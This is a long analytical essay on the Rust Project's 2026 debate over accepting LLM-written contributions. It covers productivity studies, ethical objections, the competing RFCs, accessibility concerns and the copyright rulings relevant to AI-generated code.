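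Developers' own estimates of the time saved are much higher. In a survey by METR (2026), published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would cut an hour-long task to 20 minutes, compared with 49 minutes for an 18% reduction. The same respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed before, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

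People use AI for some tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026), in a February analysis of coding agents' transcripts, warned that such tasks tend to be less valuable, so the time saved on them exaggerates the gain in productivity. LeVasseur's glossary is one of these tasks. It might have taken weeks by hand, but AI didn't save those weeks because nobody was going to do it. Rust did stand to gain a more consistent specification, which may well have been worth the effort.

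The trials fit neither side's account completely. Most compiler maintainers are more like METR's participants than like junior company developers, so a modest gain seems the best guess for the tools of late 2025. Models have improved since. In November 2026, Willison wrote about an Amazon Web Services program that a "huge swarm of agents" wrote in Rust. It had received 29,684 commits, or recorded changes, in three weeks, which is more than 1,400 a day. This shows how much code agents can now produce, but the number of commits doesn't measure the code's quality.

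For Rust, the larger gap in this evidence is that the trials measured authors' time but not reviewers'. Suppose a fix takes five hours to write by hand, and AI saves the author 18%, or 54 minutes. If the reviewer then needs an extra hour to check it, the project loses six minutes overall and uses more of its reviewers' time, which is scarcer than authors' time.

### The withdrawn Vision Doc post

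In February 2026 Matsakis called AI "a godsend" for work on the Rust Vision Doc, an effort to learn how people use Rust and what stops them, because people used to have to process so much text by hand. His *Lessons learned from the Rust Vision Doc process* (2025) reports that the group surveyed thousands of people and conducted more than 70 interviews of about 45 minutes each. However, AI-written prose caused trouble even when an experienced member had planned and edited it.

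The group's post about the challenges of using Rust, dated 20 March 2026, now opens with a retraction. Jack Huey had used an LLM to search the interview transcripts for quotations and write the first draft, as Huey explained in *What we heard about Rust's challenges* (2026). The group had chosen the points beforehand, and Huey edited the draft line by line over about three months. Many readers still noticed the LLM's style and found the post "empty". Huey and other project members withdrew the whole post.

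Huey stood by the conclusions and thought the post seemed empty partly because the interviews had mostly confirmed problems people already knew about, such as slow compilation. This is plausible, but readers had to trust that the post represented the interviews fairly, because the group had promised the interviewees privacy and couldn't share the transcripts widely even within the project. Huey also acknowledged toning down some claims that felt true but had no quotations to support them.

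The replacement kept the list of challenges but had no quotations or recommendations, only Huey's brief personal comments. Huey warned that the new version was more biased than the group's usual posts. Huey had relied on the LLM to make up for a lack of time, so removing its prose also removed much of the evidence.

In June, the group published another post based on the interviews, LeVasseur's *The many journeys of learning Rust* (2026), which quotes interviewees extensively. The post discusses LLMs only as a way to learn, and explains that it includes them because interviewees mentioned them. Some used an LLM like a search engine. The founder of a consulting company said that LLMs had made it possible to train high-school graduates as Rust programmers, though LeVasseur noted that this claim came from a single interview. Another founder asked LLMs for example code about once a month but never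 pasted it in. The founder read each example carefully and retyped it "in your own words", because this exposed small mistakes.

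## Should ethical objections to AI decide the policy?

Better models could resolve many of the complaints about AI-written code, but some contributors had objections that didn't depend on the code's quality. Cyborus04, who had made a small contribution to the standard library, had never used an LLM and didn't know how good the output was. In the Rust Project's February document, Cyborus04 wrote that the objection was ethical and would stand even if an LLM could outdo every human programmer combined.

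Few people on either side denied that AI did some harm, but the two sides disagreed about whether a programming language project should base its rules on that harm.

### The harms they named

Guillaume Gomez, who belongs to several Rust teams, wrote that AI companies had trained LLMs on stolen data and let people exploit the work of others without paying for it. Jana, of the compiler team, repeated the passage word for word and added that further debate seemed off-topic. Cyborus04 doubted that anyone could train a comparable model on licensed data alone. If so, the companies can't easily fix the problem.

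In RFC 3959, the project-wide proposal of May 2026, Clar Fon argues that publishing something does not give everyone permission to use it for any purpose, and that taking it without asking is disrespectful even where it is legal. Fon cites court documents about Meta, in which one employee wrote that using pirated material should be beyond the company's ethical threshold. Meeting notes recorded that Mark Zuckerberg wanted to "move this stuff forward", and according to the RFC, staff then went ahead without permission.

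Tomas Sedovic, the program manager, called AI's effect on the climate a "fatal flaw" and ranked every other consideration far below it. Sedovic said that power companies were keeping open coal plants they had planned to close, and that large technology companies were retreating from their promises to cut emissions. Sedovic argued that if nobody could develop and run the technology without making climate change worse, people should stop until they could. Cyborus04 accepted that data centres could run on renewable energy in theory, but wrote that their demand was growing faster than the supply.

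Clar Fon's main example was local pollution from Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, near a historically Black community. According to the RFC, xAI installed 35 gas turbines there without a permit, which raised nitrogen dioxide levels in the surrounding air by at least 79%. This is one of the RFC's more specific claims, and it has a source. Others are much weaker, such as the suggestion that the United States intervened in Venezuela partly to get oil for data centres. The RFC itself says that the evidence for its claims varies.

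It also accuses AI companies of overloading websites to collect data. Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap offer all their content as bulk downloads, but bots fetched the pages one by one. When administrators blocked the bots, similar traffic returned under false names and then from home internet addresses. Clar Fon admitted having no conclusive evidence that any major AI company was behind the traffic from home addresses.

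Cyborus04 and Clar Fon objected to the treatment of the people who filter training data and moderate content. The work can be traumatic, and companies send it to countries where they can pay less. The RFC cites reports of Kenyan workers earning under $2 an hour, but acknowledges it is hard to find out which contractors each AI company uses.

The last group of objections concerned power. Gomez wrote that a few companies owned the best models and kept raising prices while offering less for free, which widened the gap between people who could afford them and everyone else. Ralf Jung pointed out that the sellers decide who may use these services and for what, "the exact opposite" of free software. Clar Fon also objected to rising hardware prices. The price of 64 GB of computer memory rose from about $200 in November 2024 to nearly $950 in May 2026, an increase the RFC blames on demand from AI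 companies. Rust's developers can make the compiler run better on slow computers, but that doesn't help people who can't afford a computer at all.

### Is tolerating AI a way of endorsing it?

Cyborus04 thought the project could not avoid the issue by letting each person decide. In this view, LLMs are so easy to use that people overlook the harm to others, and a "live and let live" rule helps to hide that harm by treating the choice as morally neutral. Supporting developers who use AI therefore endorses AI, because it implies that the harm is acceptable. Cyborus04 also rejected the idea that AI was inevitable, arguing that companies had pushed it relentlessly and that Rust was large enough for its position to matter, so the project had a moral duty to oppose AI.

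dianne, of the compiler team, made a narrower claim. AI as it exists was built on exploitation, dianne wrote, but the same was true of other things, and dianne didn't expect the project to condemn AI publicly. The line was official support. If the project itself adopted AI tools, it would be approving of them in public, whether or not it encouraged anyone else to use them. This would rule out an official review bot, but it seems to leave room for a contributor who uses an LLM privately.

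Cyborus04's claim is too strong as a general principle, because an organisation can permit something while openly discouraging it. The August policy does this when it lets members submit LLM-written changes to critical code. The claim is more convincing as a prediction about influence. fee1-dead thought that even a small step, such as adding an `AGENTS.md` file, could lead people to conclude that "maybe AI isn't so bad after all". Jayan Sunil, who set the ethical questions aside, also expected an official "stamp of approval" to make people feel less guilty about submitting slop.

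Some of AI's supporters responded to the ethical objections. Niko Matsakis called AI's problems "huge" and power use the worst of them, but didn't think refusing to engage would solve them. He was working on agents that could use smaller models on a person's own machine, and wanted governments to tax carbon and cap consumption. Marco Ieni compared AI to an air conditioner or a car, something to use responsibly, and sometimes used it to reduce the computing resources Rust's servers consumed. TC expected the problems to shrink as hardware became more efficient and companies licensed their data.

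TC may turn out to be right, but Sedovic demanded that people wait until then. Ieni's comparison is harder to dismiss, since nearly everyone accepts using some energy they could avoid using. But it doesn't answer Gomez, because using less electricity does nothing for the people whose work went into the training data.

### The case for taking no position

David Wood, the compiler team's co-lead, shared some of these concerns and disagreed with others. He thought the ethics of AI were "personal decisions" on which reasonable people would differ, and that the project should not take a stance on them. In his view, Rust had to tolerate disagreement to bring together people from different countries and cultures. He also thought every moral stance had an "invisible cost", the contributors who decided Rust was not for them.

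Wood thought the project should speak clearly about the harm AI was doing to its maintainers and respect each maintainer's choice about whether to engage with AI. He wanted the project to act on harm to itself, but to let members judge harm to the wider world for themselves.

Benno Lossin, of the Rust for Linux team, opposed both an "AI positive" and an "AI negative" stance. He called the ethical objections valid but thought that Rust could do nothing about the global state of AI and should leave the choice to the people in the project. He compared AI to editors, operating systems and languages, which programmers had always argued about without needing to agree.

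Comparing AI use to a preference for an editor treats it as a personal choice, which is the point in dispute. A programmer's choice of editor doesn't worsen the air in Memphis. If the objectors are right, AI use harms people who have no say in it, and calling it a personal choice ignores them. Wood's argument about contributors is better because it doesn't depend on the harms being small. But a permissive policy also drives people away, as several of them said in May.

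Funding further complicates the neutral position. At the time of Clar Fon's RFC, the Rust Foundation's top sponsors were Arm, AWS, Google, Huawei, Meta and Microsoft. Clar Fon argued that the project should not yield to companies profiting from AI, especially before they had asked for anything. Neither Wood nor Lossin based their arguments on the sponsors, but a project with these funders has a financial reason to prefer neutrality.

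### TC's two proposals

TC tried to write rules that people on both sides could accept. In March, TC proposed RFC 3936, *Add be present contribution policy* (traviscross, 2026), to ask contributors throughout the project for effort, accountability and compassion. The RFC grew out of a proposal that Jieyou Xu had taken to the Leadership Council, and its first title was about "low-effort contributions".

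The moderator steffahn worried that people would read the instruction to understand and check their work as permission to submit anything an AI had generated. In the same discussion, Matsakis reported counting two to four PRs a week that led to action by moderators. He thought the problem felt larger than it was, partly because people's ethical, social and climate concerns made each case so frustrating. He also recognised that some reviewers would "feel morally compromised" by reviewing AI output, and wanted to respect that without making everyone agree with them. Oli Scherer suggested that people with an AI-assisted change first ask who was willing to review it, an arrangement much like the one in the August policy.

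On 17 April TC replaced this proposal with a version that dealt only with AI. As traviscross (2026), in *Add contribution policy for AI-generated work*, TC listed five prohibitions for the whole project. Contributors could not submit AI-generated work if they:

- had not been involved in creating it;
- had not checked it with care;
- had no reason to believe that they understood it;
- could not explain it to a reviewer.

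They also could not pass a reviewer's questions to an AI and paste back its answers.

The proposal, RFC 3950, stated that not banning AI did not mean endorsing it. Clar Fon replied that refusing to take a position is itself a position and needs justification like any other. Another reader suggested that the project did not want its disagreement about ethics to prevent it from agreeing on a policy, which is a more honest defence than claiming to have no position.

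TC's version did not require people to disclose AI use, on the grounds that disclosure could damage trust within the project. traviscross cited research in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, even by other AI users and even when disclosure was compulsory. Nicholas Nethercote answered that hiding AI use was worse, because people who noticed would dislike the work and also think its author dishonest. He saw no reason for the policy to work around people's dislike of AI-written work.

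TC closed RFC 3950 on 24 May because it would have threatened people with a ban under rules that TC no longer believed moderators could enforce fairly. TC also wanted the Code of Conduct to remain the only moderation policy. The closure was TC's own decision, not a ruling by the council.

### Clar Fon's project-wide RFC

Clar Fon opened RFC 3959 on 4 May to replace TC's two existing proposals. The RFC did not try to replace Nelson's draft for rust-lang/rust, which could go ahead first. It divided LLM use into three classes and treated one of them much more strictly after 14 May.

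| Class | Meaning | First version | From 14 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | The LLM has no creative input, as in dictation, spell-checking and routine boilerplate code | Allowed | Allowed |
| Non-trivial | The LLM makes some of the creative decisions | Contributors must disclose it | Reviewers reject the contribution, but an author who disclosed the use faces no other penalty |
| Slop | The contributor submits LLM output with minimal human work | Moderators treat it as spam | Moderators treat it as spam |

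"Trivial" is broader here than in the August policy. Clar Fon didn't ask contributors to disclose trivial use, partly because reviewers often can't detect it. Contributors who weren't sure which class applied had to disclose the use.

The first version relied mainly on honesty. Some LLM users had said that they would ignore a ban and hide their use, and Clar Fon wanted them to feel safe enough to tell reviewers the truth. After 14 May, contributors would instead use disclosure to show that an LLM had not affected the result. For example, they could let an LLM generate code to learn from, but they had to explain how they had kept that code out of their own.

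Even the strict version let people post LLM output in comments if they had reviewed it, because some useful security tools work that way. It also allowed machine translations, preferably posted with the original. It forbade unsupervised LLM reviews, whereas the August policy allows approved review bots.

Clar Fon's main reason for the change was news about Colossus, a data centre in Memphis. The RFC had treated it as an extreme case that didn't represent the industry. On 6 May Anthropic announced a deal with SpaceX and xAI to use, in the words Willison quoted, "all of the capacity of their Colossus data center". Clar Fon wrote that Colossus now powered Claude Code, the tool that "basically everyone on GitHub" was using, so most people using LLMs there were directly contributing to the harm in Memphis. Clar Fon added that the RFC's other arguments already supported a stricter rule.

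The deal was real, but it is a reason to avoid one company's models, and the new rule covered all models. An open-weight model running on a laptop uses no electricity from Memphis. Clar Fon answered that few people would switch, which may be true, but a rule could have required them to. The objection to training data taken without consent supports a general ban much better, because it applies to nearly every model wherever it runs.

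At least one reader said the Memphis argument, about the unequal effect on minorities, was the most convincing part of the RFC. This person already favoured restrictions because of Rust's reputation and possible legal problems.

Others questioned the RFC's technical claims. It called coding agents "brute force" because they try something, look at the result and try again. The commenter comex pointed out that people work the same way. leo60228 said the RFC was wrong about how LLMs produce correctly formatted data, and Clar Fon cut much of that passage. These corrections don't change the ethical case, but they show the risk of combining it with a long argument that LLMs don't work. Readers who know that the tools work for them may stop trusting the rest.

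### Accessibility and consistency

The most substantial reply came from ahicks92, a blind programmer and former contributor who had worked on the compiler's reordering of fields in data structures. ahicks92 agreed that AI did some harm but thought the RFC left out its benefits. Since about Christmas, a friend who could not code had used Claude to make three games, including Civilization V, accessible to blind players. ahicks92's own project, Factorio Access, supported the latest version of the game Factorio only because of LLMs.

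ahicks92 also argued that the RFC was inconsistent. Cars, meat and Twitter were at least as harmful, and a shower used more resources than a day of Claude, but nobody proposed to ban contributors from driving or washing. Rust was "a programming language, not a social justice project". It did take some positions, such as expecting people to respect each other's pronouns, but these didn't slow its work. A ban on LLMs might leave Rust behind, so its supporters had to argue that the social issue was worth risking the project's future.

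Clar Fon (clarfonthey) took the point about accessibility seriously. The reply blamed the technology industry for serving blind people so badly that LLMs were among their best tools, and said they had every right to use them. Rust had failed them too, because its compiler marks mistakes with lines and symbols that mean little to someone using a screen reader. The RFC already allowed dictation and other uses that didn't hand the creative decisions to an LLM. Clar Fon would not extend this to non-trivial code, but admitted that some people would then be unable or unwilling to contribute, which was "not an insignificant cost".

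None of the projects that ahicks92 described would have broken the RFC's rules, which covered only work inside the rust-lang organisation. But they are examples of the kind of work Rust could lose under such a rule. Another commenter, olivia-fl, said that reviewers should reject any PR written by an LLM, even one that made Rust's error messages easier for screen readers to handle.

olivia-fl first wanted people to disclose trivial use as well, then saw a problem with this. Disabled contributors who relied on an LLM would have to reveal that they were disabled. Limiting the exception to accessibility would be no better, because people might then have to prove that they were disabled enough to qualify. The August policy does require disclosure of trivial LLM-written changes, and accessibility came up again in the public thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* once the teams had adopted it.

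On consistency, Clar Fon answered that no other tool had done so much damage so effectively to jobs, power prices, the supply of computers and Black communities. The RFC also distinguishes AI from Rust's own energy-hungry services, such as crater, on the grounds that AI use sends extraordinary amounts of money to the companies behind it. Some employers gave each developer a budget for LLM use as large as a salary. Clar Fon calculated that, even at a very low salary of $30,000, the budgets of 170 developers would equal the Rust Foundation's entire 2025 income of $5.1 million, so 200 such developers would give AI companies more than that.

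Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, suggested that an engineer earning $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of AI a year. At that rate, about 20 engineers would be enough. But these budgets cover everything the developers do at work. A ban in Rust's repositories would withhold only the part they spend on contributing to Rust, which is probably tiny for most of them. Nearly all the effect would have to come from other projects and companies following Rust's example.

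ahicks92's comparison with cars and showers doesn't excuse AI, since a group can reasonably begin with the harms closest to its own work. It does show that "AI is harmful" is not a sufficient argument for a ban. Supporters also need to explain why Rust should act on this harm in particular, and what its action would achieve. Clar Fon had a fair answer to the first part, because programmers are among AI's main customers. The answer to the second depended on Rust's influence, which nobody could measure.

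### Who would leave and who would come back

After the 14 May change, olivia-fl wrote that the project's apparent support for LLMs had ended any plans to contribute, and that the stricter RFC would be a reason to reconsider. The requirements mattered less to olivia-fl than seeing the project take the ethical issues seriously. jplatte, who had made some improvements to the standard library, felt the same way. About half a dozen people said something similar. One of them refused to contribute under anything less strict, and would still hesitate while LLM supporters held positions of power in the project.

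Clar Fon had asked people not to simply state their views on LLMs but made an exception for these comments because they showed how many people the project was turning away.

They are evidence for the effect that Wood had described, though in the opposite direction. Most of these people had contributed little or nothing so far, and several promised only to consider it. On the other side, ahicks92 said that a ban would put off potential contributors and be a reason to use less Rust in new projects. Rust would lose some people whatever it decided, but neither group is a representative sample, so the thread can't show which policy would lose more.

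### What became of the RFC

On 26 May Clar Fon asked the project's major stakeholders whether the RFC had convinced them and what the Leadership Council would want to change. On 11 June Scherer announced that the council was taking the RFC off its agenda. The council had nothing concrete to decide yet, and someone could nominate the RFC again after the teams had dealt with the rust-lang/rust policy. The RFC was still open the next day, but no team had started the formal approval process.

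Clar Fon's RFC had the further disadvantage that Clar Fon was not a project member. When TC's proposal closed, the moderation team noted that anyone may open an RFC, but said that one about AI should ideally come from a member. ahicks92 had also complained that someone so strongly opposed to LLMs could not write a fair policy about them, but few people in the debate would have met that standard. Scherer's June proposal for a committee of people with different views was a more practical solution. In July, the Rust Project described it as still under "open, active discussion".

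### Was it neutral to rule ethics off topic?

Nelson's draft for rust-lang/rust excluded the ethical arguments from discussion. Comments on the PR could not mention the long-term social or economic impact of LLMs, their environmental impact, the copyright status of their output, or moral judgements about people who use them. Nelson had asked the moderation team to help enforce this.

The purpose of the draft largely explains the rule. jyn514 had limited the policy to one repository partly because getting the whole project to agree seemed almost impossible. No wording would have settled whether AI is worth its emissions, and a single open concern could block the policy.

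The discussion of Clar Fon's RFC shows that the worry was reasonable. In that discussion, Clar Fon wrote that anyone who wasn't "a climate denialist and a racist" would at least consider switching from Claude Code to another model. In the RFC, Clar Fon asks people to direct their anger at AI companies instead of users, but a remark like this makes it hard for users to discuss the policy calmly. Clar Fon had also restricted debate by including ethical arguments in the RFC while asking readers neither to refute nor to reinforce them.

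On 15 May Drew DeVault, who founded the code-hosting site SourceHut, posted the list of forbidden topics from jyn514's draft on his blog. He added a link to the PR but no commentary. His criticism was presumably that the project had banned discussion of the most important objections to LLMs. The moderator apiraino had made a similar complaint in February, that an earlier discussion had dismissed ethical concerns as irrelevant when they belonged in the conversation.

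The exclusion was an even-handed discussion rule, barring predictions that AI would ruin society as well as predictions that it would transform the economy for the better. But people with ethical objections depended more on the excluded topics. Someone who valued LLMs for saving time could still say so, while Cyborus04, who had already set aside the quality of the code, would have had almost no argument left to make.

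The exclusion also affected what kind of policy could result. A limited experiment is a sensible way to find out whether LLM-written code is good enough and whether reviewers can cope with it. But if using an LLM is wrong in itself, the experiment adds to the wrong, and its results can't justify it. Nelson's rule excluded that objection, which removed the main argument for a complete ban before the discussion began.

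The adopted policy is still strict, because many of its supporters had other reasons to distrust AI-written code. The rule therefore didn't necessarily favour AI overall. The Rust Project says the policy is needed to protect its "shared social and technical understanding" and its community. These are values too, but they concern harm inside the project, so the policy is consistent with the distinction Wood had drawn. Nelson writes in the announcement that the policy is "not an official stance on LLMs".

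The exclusion was therefore not neutral, but it was a defensible way to reach a limited agreement. A project that works by consensus can't reasonably base everyone's rules on a moral view that many members reject, but it can limit what it asks of the people who hold that view. Under the August policy, any reviewer can refuse an LLM-written PR, including those who would feel compromised by reviewing it. They still belong to a project that merges such code when someone else agrees to review it, which Cyborus04 had called endorsement.

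## Does AI-written code create a copyright problem?

Two contributors quoted in nikomatsakis's February summary thought AI-written code could weaken Rust's legal position, however good the code was. The moderator apiraino wrote that projects were assuming good faith and hoping for the best, and called this "a huge Sword of Damocles" for free software. Ubiratan Soares, who is not a lawyer, feared that a project accepting many AI contributions might become unable to enforce its licence, including the requirement to credit authors. Soares thought any contribution that the project couldn't prove came from a person might eventually cause trouble.

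These worries combine two legal questions. The first is whether LLM output infringes copyright, since an LLM might reproduce someone else's code and the owner could object to Rust distributing it. The second is whether anyone owns the code an LLM generates. If nobody does, Rust may have nothing to license. Soares was writing about ownership, while apiraino's remark could cover both. Settling one question doesn't settle the other, because a single PR can contain both code that nobody owns and code that belongs to someone else.

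### What the Foundation's lawyers advised

The project directors, who represent the Rust Project on the Rust Foundation's board, asked the Foundation's legal counsel about accepting LLM-generated code. The lawyers had no significant concerns, according to nikomatsakis, who relayed their reasoning in one paragraph:

1. Some courts have found that AI-generated code is not subject to copyright, and others will probably agree.
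2. If a person adds original expression to the code, that person owns the addition. When the author is the contributor, or has released the addition under an open-source licence, Rust is in the same position as with any other contribution.
3. The lack of copyright in the generated part does not stop Rust from distributing it, because anyone may distribute code that nobody owns.
4. LLMs can reproduce code from their training data, especially short pieces. But lawsuits had not shown this to be a significant problem, and the pieces are often too short or too unoriginal for copyright to apply.

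Only the last point is about infringement, and the reassurance about distribution depends on that point. Even if an LLM's output has no copyright of its own, it may contain a passage that someone else holds the copyright to.

Suppose a contributor has an LLM write a new check for `tidy`, Rust's internal style checker, and then reworks part of it. On the lawyers' reasoning, the ownership of the finished code could vary from line to line:

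| Part of the code | Probable owner | What this means for Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Lines the LLM generated and nobody changed | Nobody | Rust may distribute them, but can't make others follow its licence for them |
| Original lines the contributor wrote | The contributor, or their employer | Rust distributes them under its normal licence |
| A long, original passage copied from another project | That project's author | Rust needs the author's permission, which may come with conditions |

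The advice was reassuring, but its first point went further than the rulings contributors cited, which were about pictures. O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* notes that no court had yet applied the human-author requirement to a coding tool's output. The same reasoning probably applies to code, since copyright law treats programs as works with authors.

### What the courts have decided about ownership

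The American ruling is *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture made by his "Creativity Machine", naming the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and the court agreed that US copyright law requires a human author.

The judges relied mainly on the wording of the Copyright Act. It gives authors property rights, ties the length of copyright to their lifespans, and provides for their widows and children, none of which makes sense for a machine. The Act treats machines as tools where it mentions them. The judges didn't consider whether the Constitution also requires a human author.

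The ruling is narrower than the common claim that AI-generated work has no copyright. The D.C. Circuit said that people can hold copyright in work they make with AI's help. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to consider. The judges therefore did not need to decide how much a person must contribute, the question most AI-assisted pull requests would raise.

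Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons. The refusal left the ruling in place, but the justices can still consider human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). RFC 3959, which Clar Fon submitted to the Rust Project (2026) in May, incorrectly says that the Court upheld the ruling.

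That later case could be Jason Allen's. He used the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He sued when the Copyright Office refused to register it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* summarises both sides. Allen argued that photographers get copyright even when chance affects the picture, so the Office was holding AI users to a higher standard. The government answered that his prompts were only ideas and that Midjourney had determined how they were expressed. It added that Allen could have registered the changes he made in Photoshop if he had given up his claim to the AI-generated parts.

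The government's position closely matches the Foundation's advice that people own only what they added. The case was still undecided in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). If Allen wins, a programmer who directs an LLM closely might own much more of the code it writes than the Foundation's lawyers assumed.

The European ruling in Clar Fon's RFC came from Prague's municipal court (Městský soud v Praze) on 11 October 2023. The claimant said he had asked an AI system for a picture of two parties signing a business contract, showing only their hands. A law firm put it on its website without his consent, and he sued as the picture's author.

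He lost because he couldn't prove that he had written the prompt. The judge had warned him that he needed evidence, but he had only his own statement. The judge added, though the decision didn't require it, that the picture was not a protected work because no person had created it. The prompt was at most a theme or an idea, and Czech law does not protect ideas.

The RFC quotes a study for the European Parliament that treats this remark as the court's main conclusion. The law firm CMS thought the decision had limited importance because the claim failed mostly on procedural grounds. *Artificial intelligence cannot create an author's work, the court stated* (Fučík, 2024) notes that nobody appealed, so the judgment is final. But a Czech trial court's opinion doesn't bind courts elsewhere in the EU.

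A Munich court has since dealt with the substance more directly, refusing to protect designs that the claimant had refined through repeated prompts. The claimant had compared this process to a sculptor chiselling a statue and checking each stage. Mondaq's *A German Court Rules That AI Generated Designs Do Not Benefit From* explains that the court applied the test of the EU's Court of Justice, under which a work must reflect its author's free and creative choices. The ruling is better evidence than the Prague case that European courts will want more than a series of prompts, though it too was about images.

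These rulings differ in principle from Rust's policy, under which editing LLM-written code never changes its origin. In copyright law, the edits can belong to the person who made them. If a contributor studies an LLM's fix and then writes a new one from scratch, both the policy and the law treat the new code as the contributor's own. The law does so because copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself.

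### Why Rust's licences make ownership less pressing

Rust's code is available under two licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, and users can choose either. Both are permissive, so anyone may copy, change and sell the code, even inside a closed product, as long as they keep the required notices. The GNU General Public License (GPL), by contrast, is a copyleft licence, so anyone who distributes a modified version of a GPL program must also offer its source code under the GPL.

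A licence of either kind lets people do things that copyright would otherwise forbid, on certain conditions. If nobody owns a piece of code, people need no permission to copy it and can ignore the licence's conditions.

For a GPL project, this could defeat the purpose of the licence. A company could take an LLM-written component, improve it and keep the improvements secret. Rust's MIT and Apache licences already let companies do that, so a company that took LLM-written code from Rust would gain little beyond not having to keep the notices.

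Soares was therefore right that Rust could lose its claim to attribution for some code. But this is a small loss for most users and developers, and it would apply only to the generated parts. Although the RFC opposes LLMs, it similarly concludes that no change in copyright will burden people who use Rust's code.

Other projects have weighed the risk differently. The survey of policies that jyn514 included with the Rust draft lists QEMU, a hardware emulator, as banning AI-generated code mainly over copyright and licensing. QEMU uses the GPL, a copyleft licence, but so does the Linux kernel, which the survey lists among the projects that allow AI-assisted code.

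### Could an LLM copy someone else's code?

If an LLM reproduces code that belongs to someone else, Rust can't release that code under the permissive MIT licence without the owner's permission, even if the reviewer accepted it in good faith.

People could always paste code they had no right to submit, but they usually knew where they had found it. Someone using an LLM may not know that a function closely matches one in a GPL program, and the reviewer probably won't recognise it either. Even if the contributor discloses that an LLM wrote the function, the reviewer still won't know from that whether it resembles anything in the LLM's training data.

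The most relevant court decision came after Rust had adopted its policy. Anonymous programmers with code on GitHub had sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that the companies' models produced code similar to theirs without the copyright notices. They relied on Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids intentionally removing such notices. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against them on 16 September 2026. Mullin works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief arguing for this result.

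Fenwick's *Nothing to Remove*, a law firm's commentary, interprets the decision to mean that GitHub's Copilot creates new code rather than copies with the notices stripped out. This supports the Foundation lawyers' view that lawsuits hadn't revealed a significant problem. But the claim was about missing notices, so the decision doesn't show that LLM output can never infringe copyright. The programmers also wanted to challenge what went into the models, but the court found that they hadn't given proper notice of that argument, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. They had sued AI companies, not an open-source project that merged LLM output.

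Rust's rules reduce the copyright risk somewhat, though they were written mostly for other reasons. The draft by jyn514 had a "threshold of originality" condition, named after the minimum creativity that copyright law requires. The adopted exception for trivial changes follows the same idea, since two people making such a change independently would write nearly the same thing, and neither would be likely to hold a copyright in it. Larger LLM-written changes need an author who can explain them. This requirement may discourage people from submitting long passages of unknown origin, but someone who can explain the code may still not know that it matches another project's.

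The Rust Foundation has more specific rules for its own staff. They must not use AI to introduce code that violates a copyright or an open-source licence, and they are responsible for having permission to submit what an AI generates. They also need approval to use tools whose terms claim ownership of the output. Such terms could create a problem even for code that isn't copied, because the company behind the tool might claim rights that the contributor thought they could license.

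### Licence laundering and the chardet rewrite

The RFC also accuses LLMs of "license laundering". It argues that if LLM output counts as entirely separate from the code used to train the model, anyone can use an LLM to get around that code's licences.

Clar Fon's example is chardet, a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text file uses. It was licensed under the LGPL, a version of the GPL for libraries, which requires people who distribute a modified copy of the library to share their changes. The new version was rewritten with Claude Code. If the rewrite is legally a new work, the LGPL doesn't apply to it, even though it does the same job. If it reproduces protected parts of the old code, the LGPL still applies to those parts. The RFC acknowledges that the case has many other complications.

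Programmers have long been free to write their own version of an existing program, because copyright doesn't cover what a program does. Copyleft authors still had some practical protection, since a rewrite could take months and following the licence was usually easier. An LLM can do most of that work, so the licence loses much of its practical effect. The objection therefore has some force even if every such rewrite is legal.

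Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, and within hours a developer had used AI to translate all of it into Python, according to Mondaq's *AI Code Leak Exposes the Fault Lines of Copyright*. The translation spread before anyone could process Anthropic's takedown requests for the leaked code. A direct translation is probably harder to defend as a new work than code an LLM writes from a general description, because the translator starts from the protected text.

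Few people have a reason to launder Rust's code, because its licences already allow so much. The greater danger is that a contributor asks an LLM to adapt an algorithm from a copyleft program and submits the result as new. That would be an infringement problem if the result stayed too close to the original. Otherwise the objection is mainly ethical, like the complaint about training on people's work without consent, and Clar Fon presented it that way. The RFC accepts there is a "strong likelihood" of no legal trouble for Rust.

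### What remained unconfirmed outside the United States

When the draft policy opened in April, jyn514 reported that US lawyers had initially confirmed that LLM output probably caused no problems under US law. The project still had to check with lawyers in the EU and elsewhere. Copyright was off topic in the discussion, but it came up in June, when contributors debated whether commit records should name an LLM as co-author. TheElectronWill pointed out that European law gives authors' rights only to original human creations, though how much assistance a person may use is debatable.

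Nelson's August announcement does not mention copyright or the result of any check outside the United States. Courts in some countries have not settled whether copyright protects software written by an AI agent. Canadian courts, for example, had not yet considered the question, according to the law firm Lenczner Slaght.

Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, questions the familiar answer that AI-generated work has no copyright. The best-known refusals of copyright all came from the United States. AI now writes a large share of commercial code, and Google reported that AI generated 75% of its new code in 2026. If none of that code has copyright, a very profitable industry is giving up the legal basis for much of its business. Guadamuz suggests that the law may have to change, or that existing rules may already be flexible enough to protect the code. The potential loss gives companies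 a strong reason to ask courts and legislators for protection, though it doesn't prove that courts will find an author.

Rust could probably use LLM-generated code whether or not anyone owns it. If nobody does, the project can distribute it freely, and if a country decides that the person who directed the LLM owns it, that person can license it to Rust like any other contribution. The missing advice matters more for infringement, because people distribute Rust's code worldwide and a court outside the United States might take a stricter view of copied fragments.

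## How did five teams agree on one text?

Nelson got five teams to agree partly by limiting the policy to rust-lang/rust. Kobzol complained in May that several earlier policies had been proposed for that repository alone, then stalled when someone wanted them to cover the whole project, where agreement was much harder to reach.

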